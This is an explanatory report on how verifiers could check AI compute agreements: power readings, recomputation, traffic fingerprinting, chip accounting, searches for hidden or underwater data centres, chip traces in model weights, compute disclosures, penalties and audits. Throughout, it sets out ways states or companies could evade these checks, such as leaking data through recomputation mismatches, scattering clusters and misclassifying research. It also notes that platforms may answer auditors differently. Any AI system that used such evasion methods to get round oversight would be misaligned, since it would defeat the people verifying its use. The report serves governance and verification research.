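The four papers are also not fully independent of each other. Kimpson wrote or co-wrote three of them. Baker co-wrote two and Kulp one, and both also worked on the RAND framework that recommends such sensors. Both H200 studies used the same type of probe on equipment from one firm, Amodo Design. A mistake in a shared method or instrument could affect more than one paper, though the overlap is no reason to suspect the results.

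Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings from the same type of chip. One missed the best-hidden training run. The other caught it, but also labelled all the declared reading of prompts as training. A classifier that is 97% accurate on one set of recordings may therefore do much worse on another, even when no Prover is trying to defeat it.

More people are now working on the problem. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The topics included analogue sensors such as these and recomputation, which can provide much of the information that a power meter can't.

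### Recomputing random samples

A meter reading can be consistent with the declared work even if that work never took place. The Verifier can check by repeating part of the work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to do this for training.

The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The Prover keeps a training transcript, which contains the data, the code, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. At first it gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript. A hash is a short string computed from a file with a standard formula, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The hashes therefore commit the Prover to its transcript before it knows which parts the Verifier will check, without revealing what the transcript contains.

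The Verifier then chooses some snapshots and asks for the matching parts of the transcript. A trusted computer starts from one saved version of the model, repeats the declared training steps, and checks whether they produce the next one. If the Prover invented the transcript, or substituted one from a permitted run, the result shouldn't match the snapshot.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) developed this idea into proof-of-training-data. Its checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. The Prover must fix the order of the data in advance and save its random numbers, but can otherwise train as usual. Scher and Thiergart think partial re-running can verify practically every property of a training run. They are more cautious about snapshots saved by the chips themselves, which they expect to take one to five years to develop. Because these snapshots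 are on-chip logs, they also need protection from the Prover, such as a secure signature from the chip.

Sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a tenth of the records are false, a random sample of 30 will include at least one false record 96% of the time. If only one in a thousand is false, the same chance of catching one requires a sample of 3,200. The required sample size doesn't depend on the total number of records, so the method suits a data centre that handles millions of requests a day.

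Recomputation works best if the repeated calculation gives exactly the same answer. But chips can round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so an honest Prover's results may not match perfectly. If the Verifier tolerates small mismatches, a violator can use them to hide other work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that prototypes for checking inference leave about 1% of output unexplained, and argues that this would have to fall below 0.01% for the check to slow training substantially by itself. Small gaps matter because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, consists largely of inference, so a declared customer service could hide part of a training run. As an alternative, the post suggests that the Verifier account for more than 95% of the declared chips' computing. A later note in the post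 gives a more optimistic view of whether developers could have such measures ready at short notice.

### Fingerprinting everything that goes in and out

The Prover might still leave some work out of its records. To address this, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed putting a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. The devices would hash all the data that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover would store the data itself. The Verifier could later pick some hashes at random and require the Prover to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

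The Prover worries that the device might leak trade secrets and customers' messages to a rival. The Verifier worries that the Prover might smuggle results out in details that the hashes don't cover, such as the timing of messages or unused header fields.

The design therefore does not rely on any processor that both sides would have to trust. A passive glass splitter copies the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes reach the Verifier. The device also releases messages on a fixed schedule and overwrites the spare header fields. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses for this, so neither can hide a message in them.

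The checking is also hidden from the Verifier. In one researcher's related working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. An isolated set of computers there examines the samples and gives the Verifier only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on.

Nobody has yet built or tested the whole traffic device. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to demonstrate it. They also identify a serious leak, in which a message could be hidden in the small mismatches that recomputation has to tolerate. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could send out about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage.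 They report that it is already possible under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software for it.

The device also cannot stop hidden work inside the data centre. It makes it harder to get the results out unnoticed, but only if guards and sensors ensure that there is no other channel.

### Why a false declaration has to match everything at once

Suppose the first state declares that it used 30,000 of its chips for four months to answer customers' questions, when it actually used them to train a forbidden model. Suppose also that all of these checks are in place and work.

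1. By the time the state writes its declaration, the Verifier already holds hashes of all the data that went in and out. The state can no longer change that record to suit its story.
2. The declaration has to say which questions and answers account for the traffic. The Verifier picks some at random, and the state must produce data that matches the hashes.
3. A trusted computer runs the declared model on the recorded questions. If the answers came from another model, or the messages were really pieces of a training run, they won't match.
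4. The Verifier estimates how much computing the genuine questions required. If they would have kept the chips busy for only a tenth of the time, the state has to explain the rest.
5. The state could claim that the chips stood idle, but the power meter would contradict it. In the experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, while a fully busy one draws around 370.
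6. The state could instead fill the time with invented questions. The chips would then have to answer them, which would leave little capacity for the forbidden run.

The checks depend on each other for this effect. Recomputation can confirm that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. The energy total limits what else they could have done, but the calculation of that limit assumes that the declared work ran, which recomputation can confirm. Recomputation can also help with the reference recording, because the Verifier could recompute the work that the chip supposedly did during the session rather than rely only on the Prover's claim.

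A violator could still hide work within the uncertainty of the energy total, which remains wide unless the Verifier knows the clock speed. It could also try to compromise the secure facility, which could undermine both checks if the training samples and the traffic samples both went there.

Mismatches will also occur without cheating. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and the checking software can have bugs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that a violator could blame such faults when caught, and that a Verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. It recommends testing in advance to learn which errors are normal, and disclosing information in agreed stages until both sides can tell a fault from a violation.

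All of these measurements also require the Verifier to know where the cables are. A state could pass every one at its declared sites and train the forbidden model on chips elsewhere.

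## Finding chips and data centres nobody declared

A clean reading at the first state's declared data centres is equally likely whether or not the state is hiding 30,000 chips in an undeclared building, so the reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that violation.

The hidden building still needs chips, electricity, cooling, builders and staff, and each of these can leave evidence somewhere else.

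| Evidence stream | Who produces the record | What a state would have to falsify or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Chip makers, their suppliers and dealers | Matching accounts at several companies, some of them abroad |
| Electricity supply | The power company | Its load data, unless the site generates its own power |
| Satellite and thermal images | The Verifier or a commercial satellite firm | The look of the building and its cooling equipment |
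| Construction and staffing | Permit offices, contractors and employers | Permits, orders, job adverts and workers' cover stories |
| Intelligence | The Verifier's own agencies | Nothing on paper, but it must stop people and networks from leaking |

A government can order its own power company to hand over false figures. Because it can't edit a foreign satellite's photographs, it can only affect them by changing what is visible on the ground.

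### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Chip records are the only stream in the table that can put an upper limit on the number of chips in a hidden fleet without anyone finding the building. *How to Catch a GPU*, which two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory published in July 2026, applies this idea worldwide, using Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. By the paper's estimate, further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is its rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

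For a single state, the calculation would be

Hidden chips ≤ chips that reached the state − chips inspectors have counted − chips shown to be destroyed

Suppose sales records show that 130,000 chips reached the first state. Inspectors count the 100,000 it declared, and the state proves that it scrapped 10,000. It could then be hiding at most 20,000, whether in one building or fifty. At the chip speed assumed earlier, those chips would take almost five months to reach the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

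The worldwide figure is less reassuring, since a million chips could reach that limit in about three days. It is also an upper bound only if the owners of the other chips can show them to an inspector, which is a generous assumption. An inspector may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and Epoch had located facilities holding only 15% of the 20.2 million, although it was looking only for large ones. If the Prover is a state, one of the known owners may also be helping it to cheat.

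The result is also sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between large numbers. An error of 1% in the world total is about 200,000 chips, twice the first state's declared fleet.

Smuggling makes the errors larger, since the maker's sales records may list only the middleman who bought the chips. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), from the blog A Plebe's Site, cites an Epoch estimate that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) A blog is a weak source for this figure, but if it is right, the uncertainty about smuggling alone is as large as the million missing chips.

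The best argument for chip accounting is that few companies make the parts. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that frontier chips need. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. To hide chips at the source, a violator would probably have to get a chip maker and a memory maker to make matching changes to their records.

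That protection is weaker for chips a state makes itself. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on chip clusters it developed, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). If such chips were also made in China, a foreign Verifier might have to estimate their number from China's imports of chipmaking machines and memory.

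Tracking production would also make hidden sites easier to search for. If every new chip went to a monitored facility, the Verifier would need to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began. In the worst case, the parties could halt production. According to the paper, a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

### How small a site can be before it disappears

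Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat makes a data centre identifiable from above. *How to Catch a GPU* compares three sizes of site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What else draws that much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
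| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals | Thousands of data centres, large hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, on something the size of a shipping container | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

The largest of these needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building would be unusual.

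The evidence for a cut-off near 10,000 comes mostly from one open-source project, in which Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and an intelligence agency with better images might be able to find data centres below 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges both points.

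The Verifier's access also affects what it can find. It can use satellites without anyone's permission. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, and from an angle, but they need access to the state's airspace and still show only the outside of the building. To get electricity records, the Verifier needs the power company's cooperation. None of these three sources can reveal a site of 100 H100-equivalents, because a site that small has nothing distinctive to see or measure.

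All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. The paper concludes that a Verifier could not rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. The 30,000 chips that the first state needs for a three-month run fall inside that range. A state could generate its own electricity to stay out of the power company's records, and this would attract less attention if honest data centres did the same. The paper describes concealment as under-investigated, so the range is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

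Electricity records and satellite images can each reveal data centres that the other misses. A building disguised as a warehouse may still use a suspicious amount of power, and a site with its own generators may still have visible cooling towers. The paper calls the two sources independent. That seems right for disguised sites, but both signals weaken as a site gets smaller, so both can miss a small one.

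Other streams of evidence help less with the search. Traffic between chips during training stays inside the building, and the traffic that crosses the internet is modest and easy to disguise. Vibration sensors could detect an underground site that satellites can't see, but someone has to place them nearby, so they can only confirm a suspicion.

Job adverts are easy to collect. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) found one in which the developer Z.ai boasted of an image model trained entirely on Chinese chips. The adverts reveal which kinds of chip a company uses but not how many, and a company that wanted to hide its chips could stop mentioning them.

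### A data centre on the seabed

A state might try to hide its chips from satellites by putting them under water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. They estimate that the cluster would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Existing projects are far smaller. Microsoft's full-scale test pod, for example, held 864 servers and drew 0.24 MW.

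Power and cooling would be manageable for a data centre on the seabed, since undersea cables already carry more electricity than it would need and the sea removes the heat. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, for example by unplugging and cleaning a connector, and they can't do that in a sealed pod on the seabed. The operator would need many spare chips and connections, and would still lose time.

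The cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. To see whether a thermal satellite might detect it, Teague and colleagues calculated how much it would warm the water.

Warming = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

A cluster 100 metres wide that releases 200 MW of heat would warm the water by 0.3°C if the heat mixes to a depth of 10 metres and the current is 0.17 metres per second. The sea surface naturally varies by about that much or more, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming. In a lake, where the water barely moves, the same method gives 0.7 to 2.4°C. So to hide the cluster, the state would have to avoid the sheltered water where building would be easiest.

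An underwater microphone might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The Verifier would usually have to place it inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the Verifier would need to confirm the source of the hum, probably with a sonar survey.

The state would be much more exposed while it was building. It would need pressure vessels like those that submarine yards make, and only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines. It would also need a ship to lay the power cable. About 60 cable-laying ships exist, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could do this job. They normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped broadcasting. Afterwards, repair ships would keep returning to the same patch of sea.

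Moving under water hides the site from overhead cameras but exposes it to people watching shipyards and ships. A state that finished before anyone was watching would avoid most of this exposure, and one that builds submarines has an innocent explanation for busy shipyards. Moving under water makes no difference to chip accounting, since 100,000 chips are missing from the count wherever they are. Teague and colleagues give no overall probability of detection, and their thermal and acoustic figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

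They think a violator would do better on land. Technicians can walk into a converted mine, and the excavation looks like mining. An ordinary industrial building is even easier to use, because equipment can arrive in normal deliveries. This seems right, and it suggests that a Verifier should worry more about ordinary warehouses than exotic hiding places.

### One image or one customs record

A single satellite image is weak evidence because the Verifier has to search many innocent buildings. As an invented example, suppose it examines 2,000 buildings, one of which is a hidden data centre, and its software recognises a data centre 90% of the time but wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. It will flag about 20 innocent buildings, so each flagged building has about a 4% chance of being the hidden data centre. If electricity records have the same error rates and their errors are independent of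 those in the images, a building flagged by both has about an 80% chance, which would justify asking for an inspection but not making an accusation.

Customs records have a different weakness: the exporter fills in the form. In October, Malaysian customs officers inspected a shipment at the country's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth $12.2 million, labelled as electric components. An analyst working only from the paperwork would have missed them. The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) adds that officials had seized 72 servers there in June.

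Trade totals are harder for one smuggler to disguise, but a sudden rise can have an innocent explanation. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* explained that the published category includes laptops as well as AI servers, and that the servers might have been going to Malaysia's own new data centres.

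Estimates of this trade depend heavily on the method used. Epoch AI found in September that trade figures were consistent with smugglers moving over $3 billion of advanced chips through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. C4ADS, an American non-profit, identified only $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in records from 2022 to 2025. The gap is partly because C4ADS counted only chips listed by name in the records, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (2026) notes. Its figure is therefore closer to a minimum, while Epoch's depends on how one explains an unexpected flow of goods. Factory serial numbers, or an inspector's visit to the supposed buyer, would help show how much of that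 flow was smuggling.

### Chip traces in published models

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the small group Unemployment Labs, published a new kind of evidence about hidden chip use, based on a statistical analysis of six Chinese AI models. He concluded that their developers had created the models' starting values on Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation that American companies may not export to China without a licence.

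Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from one starting number, called a seed. The chip's processing units share this job, so their number affects where each value ends up. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, repeats DePue's simplified example. If 48 units share the job, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if 40 share it, the first fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Training later overwrites most of the values, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

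DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, then ran the standard software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers in DeepSeek's V4-Flash model, while an older Hopper chip reproduced none of the preserved rows. A match like that is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it matched the disclosure every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026). A method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get all 24 right in about one test out of twenty, so the method may still make some errors. The test also can't show how the method would perform against a developer who disguised their chips, because developers who disclose their chips have no reason to disguise them.

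Some headlines went further than the evidence. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trace "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". They also said the trace does not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. They have little confidence in their estimates of how many chips each developer used. For five of the six models, they could not fully exclude a specially configured AMD chip, though they thought it very unlikely.

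Location matters because a Chinese company can use Blackwell chips without importing any. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, mentions remote access to data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell the chips. Tom's Hardware, in *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, also considers such rental legal at present.

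In February, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. This supports the statistical analysis's finding about the type of chip, but the location still depends on an unnamed official who published no evidence.

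The analysis needs more checking. Soha reports that DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he hasn't named them. In mid-November, the public code lacked the data for two of the six models, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

### Whether the trace will last

The same American official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing its model. V4-Flash came out in April with this trace intact, so the company either didn't know about it or didn't care. Until November, the trace was reliable largely because nobody had a reason to tamper with it.

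Every developer now knows about the trace, and since developers control how they create the starting values, avoiding it in future should cost almost nothing compared with the training run. Removing it afterwards may be harder, because Tong found in *SeedPrints* that a model's starting values leave a mark that persists through long training and later modifications. That persistence won't help against a developer who plans ahead and avoids leaving the trace.

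DePue's results should therefore remain good evidence for models released before November, because other people already have copies of the files. For later models, a trace of older chips will be very weak evidence, since a violator could produce one deliberately. A Blackwell trace will still be informative, because a company in China would have little reason to fake evidence against itself. Even a genuine Hopper trace can't show whether the chips were banned, because the H200, which Nvidia may sell to China case by case, leaves the same pattern as the banned H100.

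A more basic limitation is that the method works only on models whose weights are public. A state that had secretly trained a model that an agreement forbade would probably not publish it. The method could still help with chip accounting by showing that a company had used a type of chip it had not declared.

### Smaller clusters and cheaper training

An agreement's limit on training computation determines how small a dangerous hidden site can be. Four of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* reviews would ban training above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ FLOP in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the two most permissive. On the earlier figures, a violator with about three months would need 300,000 chips to break the highest limit, and those would be very hard to hide. Breaking the lowest would take only 300 chips, which would use no more power than a mid-sized business.

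A violator could also scatter a large fleet across many small sites, as Scher and Thiergart expect. Thirty sites of 1,000 chips each would be too small for satellites to recognise reliably, but the Verifier would have thirty chances to find one. If the Verifier would find a single large site 60% of the time, scattering helps the violator only if the chance of finding each small site is below about 3%, since 1 − 0.97³⁰ is about 60%. At 5% per site, the Verifier would find at least one of them 79% of the time. These figures assume that the chances are independent, but if all thirty sites used the same effective disguise, the Verifier could miss every one.

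Falling compute needs are harder to counter, because lowering the limit to match better algorithms means searching for smaller sites. If the computation needed halved every year (an illustrative rate), a model that takes 30,000 chips today would take 3,750 in three years, well below the size that satellites reliably find. For this reason, *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. It leaves out consumer graphics cards, which would make the search even harder if violators could train on them.

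Chip accounting should stay useful for longer because it doesn't depend on the size of a building, but it would have to become much more precise. If the records for the first state's 100,000 chips are wrong by 1%, the state could be hiding 1,000 chips. Those would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the error hardly matters under that limit. If the limit fell to 10²⁴, the same 1,000 chips could reach it in 29 days.

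## When declarations, audits and insiders' reports can be believed

Sales records and inspections can show how many chips a Prover has, but a Verifier usually has to start from the Prover's own declaration to learn how it uses them. A declaration is a cheap signal by itself, but it commits the Prover to one account that other evidence can contradict.

Checking a declaration against other evidence is more useful when the declaration is specific. If an AI company announces that it is slowing its research responsibly, almost nothing could prove the announcement false. But if it publishes a log in which 30,000 chips at a named site served a named model to customers from 1 to 14 November, the site's power readings, the traffic on its cables, the customers' bills and the engineers on duty could each contradict that entry. A company that lied would have to make the entry agree with all of them,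 including those it doesn't control.

Detail alone doesn't prove that a log is accurate, because software can invent a million consistent entries at almost no cost. A log becomes a costly signal only if someone compares it with records from elsewhere. The company must also commit to the log before it learns what those records contain, or it could write the log to fit them.

Honest companies also have reasons to avoid detail, because a full log of experiments would show rivals what they are working on. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* treats this as a general problem for AI verification. Each added assurance may expose valuable information, and better tools for analysing evidence make it easier to infer secrets as well as find violations. A vague declaration is therefore only weak evidence that a company is hiding a violation.

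### Compute allocation disclosures

The most developed proposal for detailed declarations by AI companies is Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026). It proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland published it with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down. A week later, Dean and Larsen set out a procedure.

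The company first logs all its computing work in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). Every entry records the type of chip and the time. Entries for research also record the job's owner, code and datasets, with links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. Entries for customer work also record the customer's account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text is later used for training. They include a transcript unless the customer has an agreement that the company will keep no data.

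The company then sorts the entries using AI classifiers and people. Any work that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes training, data generation, experiments on algorithms and the company's own use of AI models for these purposes. The company also estimates how much of its equipment stood idle.

It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research. The auditor verifies all this. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company before and after a slowdown.

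| Use of computing power | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research and the customer work that feeds into training together fall from 66% of computing power to 20%. Outsiders could partly check such a claim against the company's sales. The company would be using about two and a half times as much computing power to serve customers as before, so an auditor should ask questions if customers' use of its products had not risen much.

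### How a disclosure could mislead

Lifland says the auditor must check both that the computing power it can see is allocated as claimed and that the company isn't using any other computing power. The same two issues arose with the first state's report, but here the Verifier has some access to the Prover's offices and staff.

Dean and Larsen expect a slowdown to put companies under heavy pressure to cheat, so they consider the basic version of their scheme inadequate. Their diagram marks seven possible attacks, five on the logs and two on the later sorting. They worry most about two that need no explicit lie, in which a company moves capabilities work onto another firm's computers or classifies it as something else.

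A company's own computing log can be accurate and still mislead if the work moves elsewhere. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of an outside firm that uses the company's AI models to generate training data and sends the data back. In the log, this looks like serving a customer. The paper proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. To check that, an auditor would need purchasing records and training datasets as well as computing logs.

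Classification is difficult even for an honest company, because a project that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. The 30 sampled projects help somewhat. Projects that used more computing power are more likely to be sampled, so splitting a large project into small ones doesn't hide it. As in the earlier sampling example, if a tenth of the computing power went to disguised work, the sample has a 96% chance of including some of it. But if readers can recognise only one disguised project in three from its description, the chance of catching any falls to 64%.

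The choice of unit can also make a declaration misleading. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warned in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes in laws that depend on the count. Suppose a company has 100,000 old chips and 100,000 new ones that work 2.5 times as fast, and it uses all the new chips for capabilities research. That research takes 50% of the company's chip-hours but 71% of its computing power. Dean and Larsen propose that companies convert their figures to units of one standard chip and publish the conversion rates.

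The AI Futures Project also suggests removing the motive for misclassifying work by requiring companies to publish the results of whatever they count as safety research, along with most of the code. A company that did capabilities research under that label would pay for it alone and share the benefits with its competitors. The label would then be a costly signal, because using it would hurt a violator much more than an honest company. Honest companies would also lose something, since they might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them. The proposal therefore starts with about 5% of a company's computing power and raises the share to perhaps 25% if the rule works.

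### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. If the effects of the seven attacks add up, an auditor would have to keep each attack to less than 1% of the company's computing power on average. This seems hardest for work done on other firms' computers, which may leave no trace on the company's own machines. The 6% is a forecast by the scheme's designers, and no company appears to have tried the scheme. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

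Suppose the 6% refers to the company's total computing power. Dean and Larsen discuss a 15% cap on capabilities research, which they roughly estimate would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. A company that reported 15% might actually be using 21%, two-fifths more than allowed. That is still far below 66%, so the disclosure could confirm that a large slowdown had happened.

It could not rule out one forbidden training run. At a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 48 days. A Verifier enforcing a limit on single runs would need much more precise evidence than one checking whether a company has changed its priorities.

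The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that limits on inputs such as computing power "seem fairly easy to game". He would follow them with safety standards, then direct limits on the speed of progress. The UN's view seems reasonable for counting chips at a cooperative company, but Dean and Larsen's own list of attacks supports Leicht if the company wants to cheat.

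The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally than cap their research computing. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Lifland says Hubinger's approach would still need disclosures, because an auditor would have to know that none of the company's chips was running a restricted model.

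### What penalties can do

A company that lies in a blog post may face no penalty beyond embarrassment, so Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to go through a channel that carries penalties for false reports, starting with the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53. The law bars developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

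The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. A developer that breaks the rules on such models, or gives the Commission misleading information about them, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

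For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. Multiplying each maximum fine by the chance of exposure gives the expected cost of one lie.

| Chance of exposure | Expected fine under SB 53 | Expected fine under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $600,000 | $900 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $150 million |
| 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose hidden research is worth $500 million to the company. The Californian fine would not deter the company even if exposure were certain, because even with a separate fine for each fortnightly report, the total would be only $26 million a year. The European fine would deter it if the chance of exposure were above one in three.

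A fine doesn't deter a company from lying if nobody outside can detect the lie and its leaders and staff all agree to tell it. But they may not all agree. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would check the figures more carefully if a false report could get them into trouble. That should catch honest mistakes and some violations that managers hid from their superiors. An engineer may also be more willing to refuse an order, or report it, if following it means falsifying a legal document.

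Dean and Larsen would eventually like compute disclosures to appear in financial filings or in reports that a stronger law requires. Under American securities law, executives who knowingly certify a false financial report can go to prison, and investors can sue over misleading statements that cost them money. More AI companies are coming under these rules, including Anthropic, whose shares went on sale in November, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*. But a company that secretly did more research than it declared might well please its investors until the truth came out. Securities rules are therefore more useful for punishing a false declaration than for discovering it.

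Penalties also need someone willing to impose them. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would bring California's approach into federal law. It would give enforcement to a single under secretary of commerce and permanently stop the states from enforcing their own versions. If that official had no interest in enforcing it, nobody else could. The problem is worse when the Prover is a government, because a foreign Verifier can hardly expect it to prosecute its own officials for lying on its behalf.

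### Who audits, and what they can see

An auditor can raise the chance of exposure, but not if it sees only what the company chooses to show. Audits of certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, have this weakness. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* notes that auditors, whom the company pays, often check a small sample of transactions drawn from evidence the company supplies.

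Payment is the easier problem to fix. A regulator could collect a fee from every AI company and choose the auditors itself, so that no auditor would lose a client by being strict. But even an impartial auditor would miss work that the company had left out of the log, unless it compared the log with records the company can't easily edit, such as a cloud provider's invoices or readings from an outside power meter.

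Auditors also need enough access to investigate their doubts. With the employee-like access that Amodei proposes, an embedded evaluator could question an engineer or open a training log without waiting for the company to prepare documents. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows "at least some form of embedded evaluators", wording which suggests that evaluators described as embedded can have different amounts of access.

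A company may behave differently where its auditor can't see. Burnat (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, models audits that protect private data by adding random noise to the answers. The auditor has a limited privacy budget and must decide which kinds of harm to measure more precisely. The developer responds by shifting its safety work, and may neglect the harms that the audit measures poorly. The audit results would then improve without a reduction in overall risk.

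A company can also change its answers to an auditor without changing what other users see. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* examines platforms that do this to a regulator, and proposes that auditors compare the answers with what they already know about the task. That knowledge must not come from a public dataset, because the platform could consult it too.

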